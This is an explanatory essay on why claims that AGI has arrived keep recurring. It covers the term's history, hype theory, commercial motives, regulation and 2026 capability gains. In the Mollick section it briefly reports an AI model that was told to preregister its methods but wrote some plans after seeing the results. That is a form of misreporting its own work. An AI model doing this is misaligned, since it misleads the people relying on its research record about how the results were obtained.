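# Public Perception of AGI and the Role of Media Hype in Its Recurring Debate

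## What AGI means and how the debate keeps returning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Researchers have never agreed on how wide the range must be, or on which people the machine has to match, but several of the largest AI companies say they are building it. Every few months someone prominent announces that AGI is close or already here. News outlets report the claim, other experts dispute it, and interest fades until a new claim restarts the debate.

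Announcements about AGI can differ widely. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory Google DeepMind, said at a live podcast recording in Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" the highest human creativity, which his definition of AGI requires. Kantrowitz published the exchange in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026). In September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", which The Next Web reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). AI improved in the eight months between these statements, but the two men were also using different definitions. Hassabis wanted a machine that could do what Einstein and Picasso did, while Huang had agreed in March to a much odder standard, an AI able to build a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg noted in *AGI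 is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) that Huang's September post did not mention even that standard.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is older than DeepMind or OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used it in a 1997 nanotechnology conference paper on military rivalry, now in the Foresight Institute's online archive, but hardly anyone noticed. He raised the possibility that "advanced artificial general intelligence" would come within the first few decades of the twenty-first century. According to the history of the term in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026), he meant systems that could "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation.

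The term AGI spread from a separate coinage around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, and said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that it lacked "pizazz". He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only afterwards.

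The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using a rival term, "strong AI", but Goertzel had two objections to it. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of systems like the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers had also already given "strong AI" a different meaning. John Searle used it for the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" does not imply that a system has a mind in this sense. Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, conceded that it had problems that critics still raise, since no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

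Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a new word because they thought the field had given up on its original aim. In "Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", the opening chapter of *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), which they edited, they wrote that the vast bulk of AI research concerned "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or proving theorems. The book's preface opens with a similar complaint from Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Theirs was a minority cause, and Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s was thought "a nutcase".

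Goertzel's definition in the book, which Kahn reproduces, requires a system to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, to be able to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and to be able to learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was made. The definition doesn't compare the system with human beings, so a system could in principle meet it while being far less capable than an ordinary adult, or fail it while outperforming every adult at most jobs.

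Companies then adopted the term. DeepMind's founders put it on the front page of their first business plan in 2010, Kahn reports, and OpenAI made it part of its mission. In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered at the time. The charter, which is still on OpenAI's website, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", the definition that people in the industry quote most readily.

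Unlike Goertzel's definition, the charter's does not mention self-understanding or learning. It requires a system to outperform people at paid work, whereas Legg's looser versions require only that it do the kinds of things people typically do. The charter does not explain what "most" means. Counting kinds of job, hours worked or wages paid would give three different thresholds, and a great deal of valuable work is physical. Eight years later, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which mentions AGI twice without defining it.

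### AGI, ordinary AI and superintelligence

Goertzel's contrast between narrow and general AI was easy to apply until large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made it harder. Their makers train them on one task, predicting the next word of a text, but they can then do many others. In an interview with Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. He concludes that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. Anyone who thinks the term also requires human-level skill will disagree, but the distinction is useful either way.

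Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields, but the line between it and AGI is often unclear in practice. Hassabis draws the line at what a human brain can do. He places discovering general relativity on the AGI side because Einstein did it with a human brain, but considers thinking in 14 dimensions superhuman because nobody can do it. When Kantrowitz suggested that a single system able to do what Einstein, Mozart and the best athletes did would already be superintelligent, Hassabis disagreed. Others confuse the two terms. The host of Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, introduced AGI as AI that is "smarter than humans at just about everything". Huang's announcement will seem absurd to listeners who accept that definition and several years late to those who accept Agüera y Arcas's.

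### Hype and what expectations do

Critics of these announcements call them hype, often meaning simply that they are false. Scholars of technology use the word more carefully. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) brings together much of their work, which points to two features of hype. The first is grand promises meant to persuade investors, officials and the public that a technology is desirable and inevitable. The second is a rise in expectations and attention, often followed by disappointment. Hype requires both, so a wild promise that nobody hears does not qualify, and neither does a surge of interest in soberly reported results.

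Neither mark of hype settles whether the promise is true. Belsunces Gonçalves allows that hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs, though he includes overpromising in his definition and is plainly suspicious of hype. Calling a claim hype is therefore not an argument against it. If Huang's post was hype, we learn something about its tone and reception, but not what GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model he was praising, can do.

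The best-known model of hype is the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which expectations inflate, collapse and then settle at a sensible level. Critics have called it simplistic, and it fits AGI badly because talk of AGI keeps returning and never settles. Belsunces Gonçalves proposes the term "deep hype" for a promise set so far ahead, and so vaguely, that nobody can check it now. Vagueness helps such a promise last. It is hard to recover from the failure of a narrowly defined product such as insulin, but the backers of a broad technology can change its application or its name and carry on. This explains much of why the AGI debate recurs, but some AGI promises do come with dates. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had forecast that a model working at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and a forecast like that can be proved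 wrong once the date passes.

People act on a promise before they know whether it will come true. Investors who hear that a technology will transform the economy, and that the chance to get in is closing, invest early for fear of missing out. Rivals match them, and the money pays for the computers and researchers that might make the promise come true. Altman writes that OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" because it believes in a future of universal prosperity. The sums are large enough to affect people who have never heard of AGI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that capital spending by the biggest cloud companies, now around 2% of GDP a year, accounts for some of the rise in real interest rates since 2021. Not all of that spending is a bet on AGI. Nvidia took in $96 billion in a single quarter of 2026 from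 customers buying chips both for current use and for what they hope to do later, and nobody can cleanly separate the two.

Expectations about AGI also appear in rules and contracts. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so a forecast would decide whether a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars keeps competing.

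The effect on government policy is less certain. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI promises make regulation look obsolete and make private companies look like the proper guardians of the future. His evidence is statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters, which can show what they want from lawmakers but not how lawmakers responded. The same expectations can also support a case for more rules. According to the Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026), Hassabis called at Davos for international agreement on minimum safety standards because he expects the technology to affect everyone.

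### Winters and recent cycles

Interest in AI has risen and fallen since researchers founded the field in 1956. An "AI winter" is a period when attention and support fall away after the hopes of a boom have gone unmet. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) traced one such winter in the New York Times. From more than 3 million articles published between 1986 and 2016, Fast and Horvitz extracted some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to rate each one for relevance and mood. The share of articles discussing AI fell with the winter that began in 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995, only seven years before Goertzel and his friends were looking for a book title. It climbed steeply from late 2009, after neural networks, the technique behind today's systems, had begun to do well on language and perception.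 Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The study covers only one newspaper, and Fast and Horvitz do not claim to know what caused the rise.

The recent waves are much closer together than that. Kahn's history supplies the dates for 2025.

- January 2025: Altman writes in a blog post, "Reflections", that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI.
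- August 2025: OpenAI releases its model GPT-5.
- January 2026: the Davos meeting holds a session called "The Day After AGI", with Hassabis and Amodei.
- March 2026: Huang says "I think we've achieved AGI" on Lex Fridman's podcast, the subject of Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*.
- September 2026: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launches GPT-6 Astra with the words that head Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

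The list is surely incomplete. By Fortune's count, Huang alone had declared AGI twice before September.

### Four explanations

There are four possible explanations for why the debate about AGI keeps returning. One is that companies promote AGI to attract investors, customers and staff. Another is that AI keeps improving, and new developments set off each wave of attention. A third is that conferences give executives a stage and newsrooms turn their remarks into headlines. The fourth is that the term has no settled meaning, so nobody can show that a claim about AGI is wrong and anyone can make it again.

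All four explanations could be partly right, but they lead to different predictions. If money drives the claims, they should cluster around product launches and fundraising and come mostly from people with something to sell. If progress drives them, they should follow measured gains, and forecasters with nothing to sell should also be moving their dates. Astra's launch fits both explanations, because OpenAI was selling a better model. Huang's March remark gives more support to the third, since he made it in an interview, not at the release of a new system, and it still made headlines. That explanation also depends on how often this happens and whether the coverage changes what the public believes. If the fourth is right and the lack of a definition sustains the argument, an agreed test of AGI should quiet it. Otherwise, the claims will probably continue under another word, and Altman had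 already moved on to superintelligence in his "Reflections" post.

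## The view that companies promote AGI because it pays

Large AI models cost a great deal to build before they earn anything, so their makers have to persuade investors to pay for something that does not exist yet. Critics think this need explains most of the talk about AGI. In the spring of 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on stage how his company would make money. He said he had no idea, but that OpenAI had made investors "a soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said he actually believed this would happen. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Own Some Users*, summarized the plan as "We will create God and then ask it for money".

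Merchant recounts the exchange in *AI Generated Business*, his 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, an American institute critical of the large technology companies. He went through OpenAI's announcements and found that the term AGI mostly appeared when the company was raising money or wanted to remind the press of its mission. In 2015 the founders spoke of "human-level AI". AGI became central with the charter of April 2018, two months after OpenAI announced that Elon Musk was leaving and that it was looking for more funders. In July 2019 the company announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft to help it build "beneficial AGI". In May 2024, after the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, the company announced a safety council and a new model that would bring it closer to AGI. Merchant concludes that by then AGI had become "purely a marketing term, disconnected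 entirely from the research sphere".

Merchant's timeline is suggestive, but he picked the events himself, from one company, and did not count how often OpenAI talked about AGI when it was not raising money. One entry also counts against his theory. In January 2023 OpenAI announced a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft, ten times the size of the 2019 deal, without mentioning AGI. Merchant implies that ChatGPT was popular enough by then that OpenAI didn't need to mention it. He notes that the term returned in March, when growth may have been slowing and Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. If the term's presence and absence both fit the theory, the timeline is a weak test of it. The remark about research is also too strong. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes it with approval, yet reports in the same paper that AGI has become a guiding goal of AI research.

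### How deep hype works

Most hype forms around a product, and people find out fairly soon whether the product works. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars. Musk called the problem almost solved in 2015, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2017 that the industry could realise the vision "right now". Anyone could check these claims against the cars on the road, and Musk has repeatedly had to qualify his.

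Deep hype avoids this kind of check because it promises a transformed civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Belsunces Gonçalves also classes nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces as deep hype. Ordinary hype hurries investors by suggesting that their chance is about to disappear, whereas deep hype can hold their interest for decades because there is no deadline at which they would all be disappointed.

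He thinks four uncertainties are built into the idea of AGI and keep its promises open.

- The concept is uncertain. Most papers on AGI never say what "general" means, and those that do disagree about how general a system should be.
- The application is uncertain. A program for reading X-rays can fail at reading X-rays, but Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AGI could cure terrible diseases, find new sources of energy and let people colonise the galaxy.
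- The timing is uncertain. In 2011 Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, which could mean eight years or twenty.
- The value is uncertain. Nobody has a clear account of how AGI would make money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, then let investors earn a capped profit, and reportedly agreed with Microsoft on a profit figure that would count as AGI.

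Venture capitalists back young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. They can't check a promise as vague as AGI, but they can imagine how much they would lose by missing out on it. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that these investors explicitly encourage founders to overpromise. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion for AGI research, more than any private technology start-up had ever raised in one round. A deal that large puts pressure on rivals to make similarly large promises or explain to their own backers why they are aiming lower.

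The last step is to make a new promise before the old one is due. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) gives an example. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon", but that it was not the goal and artificial superintelligence would come after it. Three months later SoftBank led the $40 billion funding round. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, see AGI as a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. In their view, its definitions mostly suit the financial interests or fringe beliefs of the people who offer them.

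*The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs* (Markelius, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how the excitement spreads beyond investors. Designers give chatbots human traits, and users then credit the programs with intentions and competence. Workers afraid of being left behind exaggerate what they know about AI, and companies label many products as AI. Fear of missing out affects large firms and governments too. The accounting firms EY and KPMG committed $1.4 billion and $2 billion to generative AI, and the official strategies of the United States, China, Germany and France all present AI as inevitable. But a job applicant who exaggerates on a CV, or a ministry that worries about China, needs no prompting from an AI company, so the companies' own promises can explain only part of the excitement.

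The funding explanation is plausible, but Belsunces Gonçalves has not tested it. He calls his paper theoretical, and he writes that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles but never matches a forecast to a funding round. Company filings and the record of past forecasts, which a later section examines, allow a stricter test. He also doesn't rule out that investors were paying for something they could already see. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users by February 2023. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, blames the frenzy around ChatGPT on media spectacle and the opportunism of "some reckless private actors", but that frenzy began with the release of a working product.

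Another difficulty is that Belsunces Gonçalves classes AGI as a fiction because it is "not technically feasible", even though he reports that researchers disagree about whether it is feasible. Anyone who considers the question open will not accept this premise. Without it, he has shown only that promises about AGI are hard to check, which does not mean they are false.

### Profit and truth

A company that was close to building AGI would also raise as much money as it could and tell everyone. A commercial motive, however well documented, is therefore only a reason not to take a claim on trust, and can't show that the claim is false. Markelius and colleagues say early on that whether the hype is out of proportion to the technology is beyond the scope of their paper, although they later argue that the hype stretches far beyond actual capabilities. Thais cannot set the question aside, because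 she defines AI hype as claims that lack sound experimental or theoretical support. A critic using her definition has to examine the evidence for each claim before calling it hype, and knowing who profits doesn't help with that.

She also blames funders who expect quick returns, because they reward researchers for exaggerating the speed and novelty of their work and playing down safety concerns. The Chinese company Baidu, for instance, cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, so that it could advertise a better result. Cases like this show that money distorts claims in AI, but they are easier to identify than an exaggerated promise about 2030, because others could check Baidu's score and nobody can yet check the promise.

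Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, offers a different reason why company leaders and sceptical academics disagree. He told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to work for the companies betting on them. This would explain the companies' optimism without anyone lying, though money still determines which optimists get computers and publicity. It is the most defensible form of the commercial explanation, but much milder than calling AGI a marketing term.

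### Warnings as advertising

AI executives also warn that their products could be catastrophic, and critics argue that these warnings help sell the products by making them seem powerful. Merchant argues that a possibly all-powerful product is even more appealing to managers who hope to save on labour. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the same point more lightly, suggesting that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails.

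Warnings can also make the company that issues them look indispensable. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that the companies present themselves as frightened of the machine but willing to sacrifice themselves by operating it, which makes everyone else depend on them. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers an identity and payment system for a world changed by AI, so Altman is selling both the problem and a remedy. Belsunces Gonçalves also borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that draw attention away from present ones, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs.

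The standard example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI withheld in February 2019 as too dangerous to release. The company received its heaviest press coverage since its founding. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* adds that OpenAI later released the model and that the only result was more curiosity about the company.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos in April 2026 looked similar. The company said the model was too good at finding security flaws for general release, and gave access to eleven organisations, including Google and Microsoft. Altman accused his rival of marketing by fear. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared the approach to announcing that you have built a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million. The AI Now Institute's *Related Press* quotes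 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, calling Mythos "a strategic announcement". She objected that the restricted release kept independent experts from evaluating the company's claims.

Her objection about what outsiders could verify is fair, but it leaves open whether Anthropic was right. The Straits Times columnist suspects that Anthropic was preparing the ground for a share offering, but still calls the evidence unsettling because Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. Altman is also an unreliable critic. He competes with Anthropic, and in February 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, he himself called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Even while attacking Anthropic, he conceded that some safety worries were legitimate.

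Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that warnings about AI are not a sales technique, because people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Some people have risked or given up money to give their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, and wrote that the danger was "not a marketing stunt". By contrast, Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

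The leaders' worries can also predate their companies. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed, so it is very hard to believe that he invented the danger to sell Claude. But an episode that Alexander quotes from the New Yorker partly supports the critics. In 2017 Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, presented a plan to stop AI companies from racing each other. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, the executive who announced the "AGI era" in September 2026, kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

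Alexander's evidence is about warnings and gives much less support to triumphant claims. A researcher can fear extinction without thinking AGI has arrived, so neither the survey nor the resignations make Huang's announcement more credible.

Merchant had answered this objection two years earlier. He thinks many people at OpenAI clearly do believe in the risks, but that their sincerity is "immaterial" because the risks serve marketing anyway. Serazio likewise calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and says that real danger and real advertising are compatible. They are right about that, but the reply changes the theory. If Amodei would have issued his warnings without a company to promote, profit doesn't explain why he issues them, though it may still explain why they come with a product launch and a slick video.

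Nobody in this dispute has measured whether warnings raise sales. They don't seem to help with the general public. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced, Amodei accepts that people view AI negatively, though he blames decades of distrust in companies and governments more than warnings by AI leaders. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes that included efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The advertisements he describes offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters. If warnings help sell AI at all, it is probably to investors and to large firms buying security.

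### The effect on regulation

Other critics share Belsunces Gonçalves's view that promises of AGI make regulation look obsolete. AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", according to *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of the AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). The chapter's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data centres' energy use by arguing that people will not organise themselves to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to limit data centres. The same reasoning gives governments an excuse to delay regulation, because they can claim that nobody can stop the race to AGI.

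Hanna and Bender go further and call AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract. They cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to "crash wages" while making goods almost free, and Altman's idea that everyone might own a share of an AGI's computing power. They add that promises of AGI helped motivate the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed as part of a 2025 bill. The Senate removed the ban from the bill that July.

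Belsunces Gonçalves also describes the opposite tactic, in which companies ask for rules that they will then help to write. He points to Altman's Senate testimony on 16 May 2023 and to the open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, which he places six days after the hearing. The letter came out in March, almost two months before the hearing. This small error matters because the argument is about who first raised concern in Washington.

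If the large companies were using fear to keep the market to themselves, they would probably agree on the rules they want. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) describes a July 2026 dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google and OpenAI, which both depend on selling access to closed models, joined a public letter that Anthropic would not sign. Amodei had to explain that he had never called for a ban on open models. Critics can rightly answer that competitors have different interests and that both sides of the dispute still take very powerful AI for granted. But if optimism, alarm, calls for regulation and opposition to regulation all count as evidence of the same strategy, it's hard to say what would count against the theory.

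People outside companies also make large promises about AI to governments. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a failed programme to advance AI generally, which the AI Now Institute compares with today's race. Hopes for new weapons and fear of Japan drove the programme at a time when no company was selling AGI.

Some critics of the industry doubt that exposing hype would achieve much. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, for example, argues that false claims about AI are worth opposing but have little to do with the most pressing issues. Examples from the AI Now Institute support this view. Nurses want a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents object to facial recognition in their children's classrooms. Both complaints would remain if executives stopped talking about AGI, or if AGI arrived.

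## The view that attention returns because AI keeps improving

The AGI debate may return so often simply because AI keeps improving. On this view, each wave of attention follows a real advance, and publicity only affects how much attention the advance gets. The case is strongest for 2026, when AI improved faster than most experts expected, including experts with no commercial interest in it.

### What AI could do by December 2026

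METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the software jobs they can finish. It estimates how long each job takes a human engineer, then finds the longest jobs a model can complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. At the start of 2025 that length was under an hour. By June 2026 it was more than a working day, according to Economist reporting cited in Faster, Please's *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities were getting harder to measure. This is presumably partly because someone has to work out how long people need for jobs that take days or weeks.

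METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment comparing two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Fable 5. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of the models and gave everyone eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. One task can't show how much Fable 5 helps in general, but random assignment rules out the possibility that better engineers chose the better model.

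The most startling gains came in mathematics. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told the Epoch AI podcast that models had not really solved problems that require creativity. The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) considered his assessment out of date by May. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, that month. Within a week, it adds, human researchers had used the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture. In September an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize.

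On 6 October OpenAI published the same model's results on a list of about 4,000 open problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), a reprint from The Economist, reported results on 372 of them. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI counted 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The model failed on more than nine in ten of the listed problems, but specialists had failed to solve them too, and each success took, on average, about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber uses.

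On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main library announced their "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale*). According to djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, AI had by then solved or helped people to solve dozens of open problems within a few months, which was unprecedented in the history of science. In the middle of 2025, the big news had still been that AI could match the best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release alone appeared to settle 90 of the 500 most important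 open problems, as ranked by AI systems.

The evidence from other fields is less dramatic. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, compared four very different tests and found steep gains on all of them. In one, GDPval, industry experts compare AI's work with that of experienced people on complex tasks. In *The Shape of the Thing*, he reported that the best models equalled or beat top performers 82% of the time, but added that every such test has flaws and that most organisations had hardly changed.

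### The argument from generality

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who dates AGI to the first language models, made his case at length in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, written with Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. It begins with older systems that did only what their designers had chosen. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. Even systems with several skills were limited to the ones their engineers had selected.

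Language models have no such list. A user can describe a new task, or give a few examples of it, and the model will attempt it without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think this ability matters most, because it extends a model's range from what its training text contained to whatever a user can describe. The models also work across topics, kinds of task, languages and media such as text and images. The models' many mistakes don't change the two writers' conclusion, since historians still regard ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable. In their view, fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would produce superintelligence.

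They also sort the objections into two kinds, which helps in judging the critics of 2026. A prescriptive objection is that a system must work in a certain way, for example by manipulating explicit symbols, to count as AGI. They reject this because they think passing a good test should be enough. An empirical objection is that a method will never work, and a system that uses the method and passes the test refutes it.

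Their claim of competence is narrower than their title, covering information tasks that people can do, describe in ordinary language and score. Much professional work cannot be scored. Their argument also fits poorly with the explanation that attention returns because AI keeps improving. If AGI arrived with models that still made simple arithmetic mistakes, it did not arrive with any of the results of 2026. The essay therefore explains why someone could reasonably announce AGI in 2023, but not why the announcement keeps making news. Still, the conclusion has support outside the industry. Johnson reported for the University of California San Diego that four of its academics, from fields including the humanities and data science, argued in Nature that AGI was already here.

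### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Mollick gave a more demanding definition in his newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2026, describing AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he acknowledges, most actual jobs. He had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch and called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it matched experts at many tasks but fell well behind them in parts of others.

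Mollick tested it on unrelated tasks. He asked Fable to turn his tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions, but Fable used the code of the keyboard's two control apps to work out how to change the lights and read the knob, and it wrote six playable games on the first try. He then asked for a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of work a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who grades business plans for a living, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had brought him this one. Fable estimated that the business had a 20% to 40% chance of success.

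In the most demanding test, Fable had to find an open question in the study of entrepreneurship, locate data, and plan and write a research paper. It chose to study the fees governments charge to register a company. Registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity did not change to match, so the extra companies were probably not doing much. Mollick spent less than an hour on the paper and thought it was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

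The gaps Mollick found were mostly failures of judgment. The paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had told it to register its methods in advance, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. He also asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable never found these faults itself, though it could fix each one within minutes once Mollick complained.

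Mollick chose and judged these tasks alone, with no human expert doing the same work for comparison, and he stopped the business before learning whether Fable could run it. But he takes no money from the AI companies, as the physician Eric Topol noted when introducing their conversation in *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026). Few other people could have checked his results. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time.

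The label "Jagged AGI" is older than the model. Willison (2025) quoted Mollick using it in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, to mean systems that were superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. By November 2026, Mollick was saying that simple errors and invented facts were no longer the problem. The models had improved a great deal in those nineteen months, but the label still seemed to fit.

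### How steady progress produces waves of news

Companies improve their models continuously but release them in steps, so outsiders see months of progress at once. When Fable 5 came out in June, Mollick (2026) called it "a very real leap" over every model he had used, in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*. Progress can look different inside a company. METR studied Anthropic's unreleased models as well as its public ones, and estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could still see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace.

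The way people measure progress adds to the effect. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig borrow an example from the researchers Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. On a test that contains only sums of five-digit numbers and gives no partial credit, small models get everything wrong until, at a certain size, a model suddenly gets most of the sums right. If the test includes shorter numbers and gives partial credit, the same models improve gradually. News coverage resembles the harsher test, since a model that has almost proved a famous theorem doesn't make the front page.

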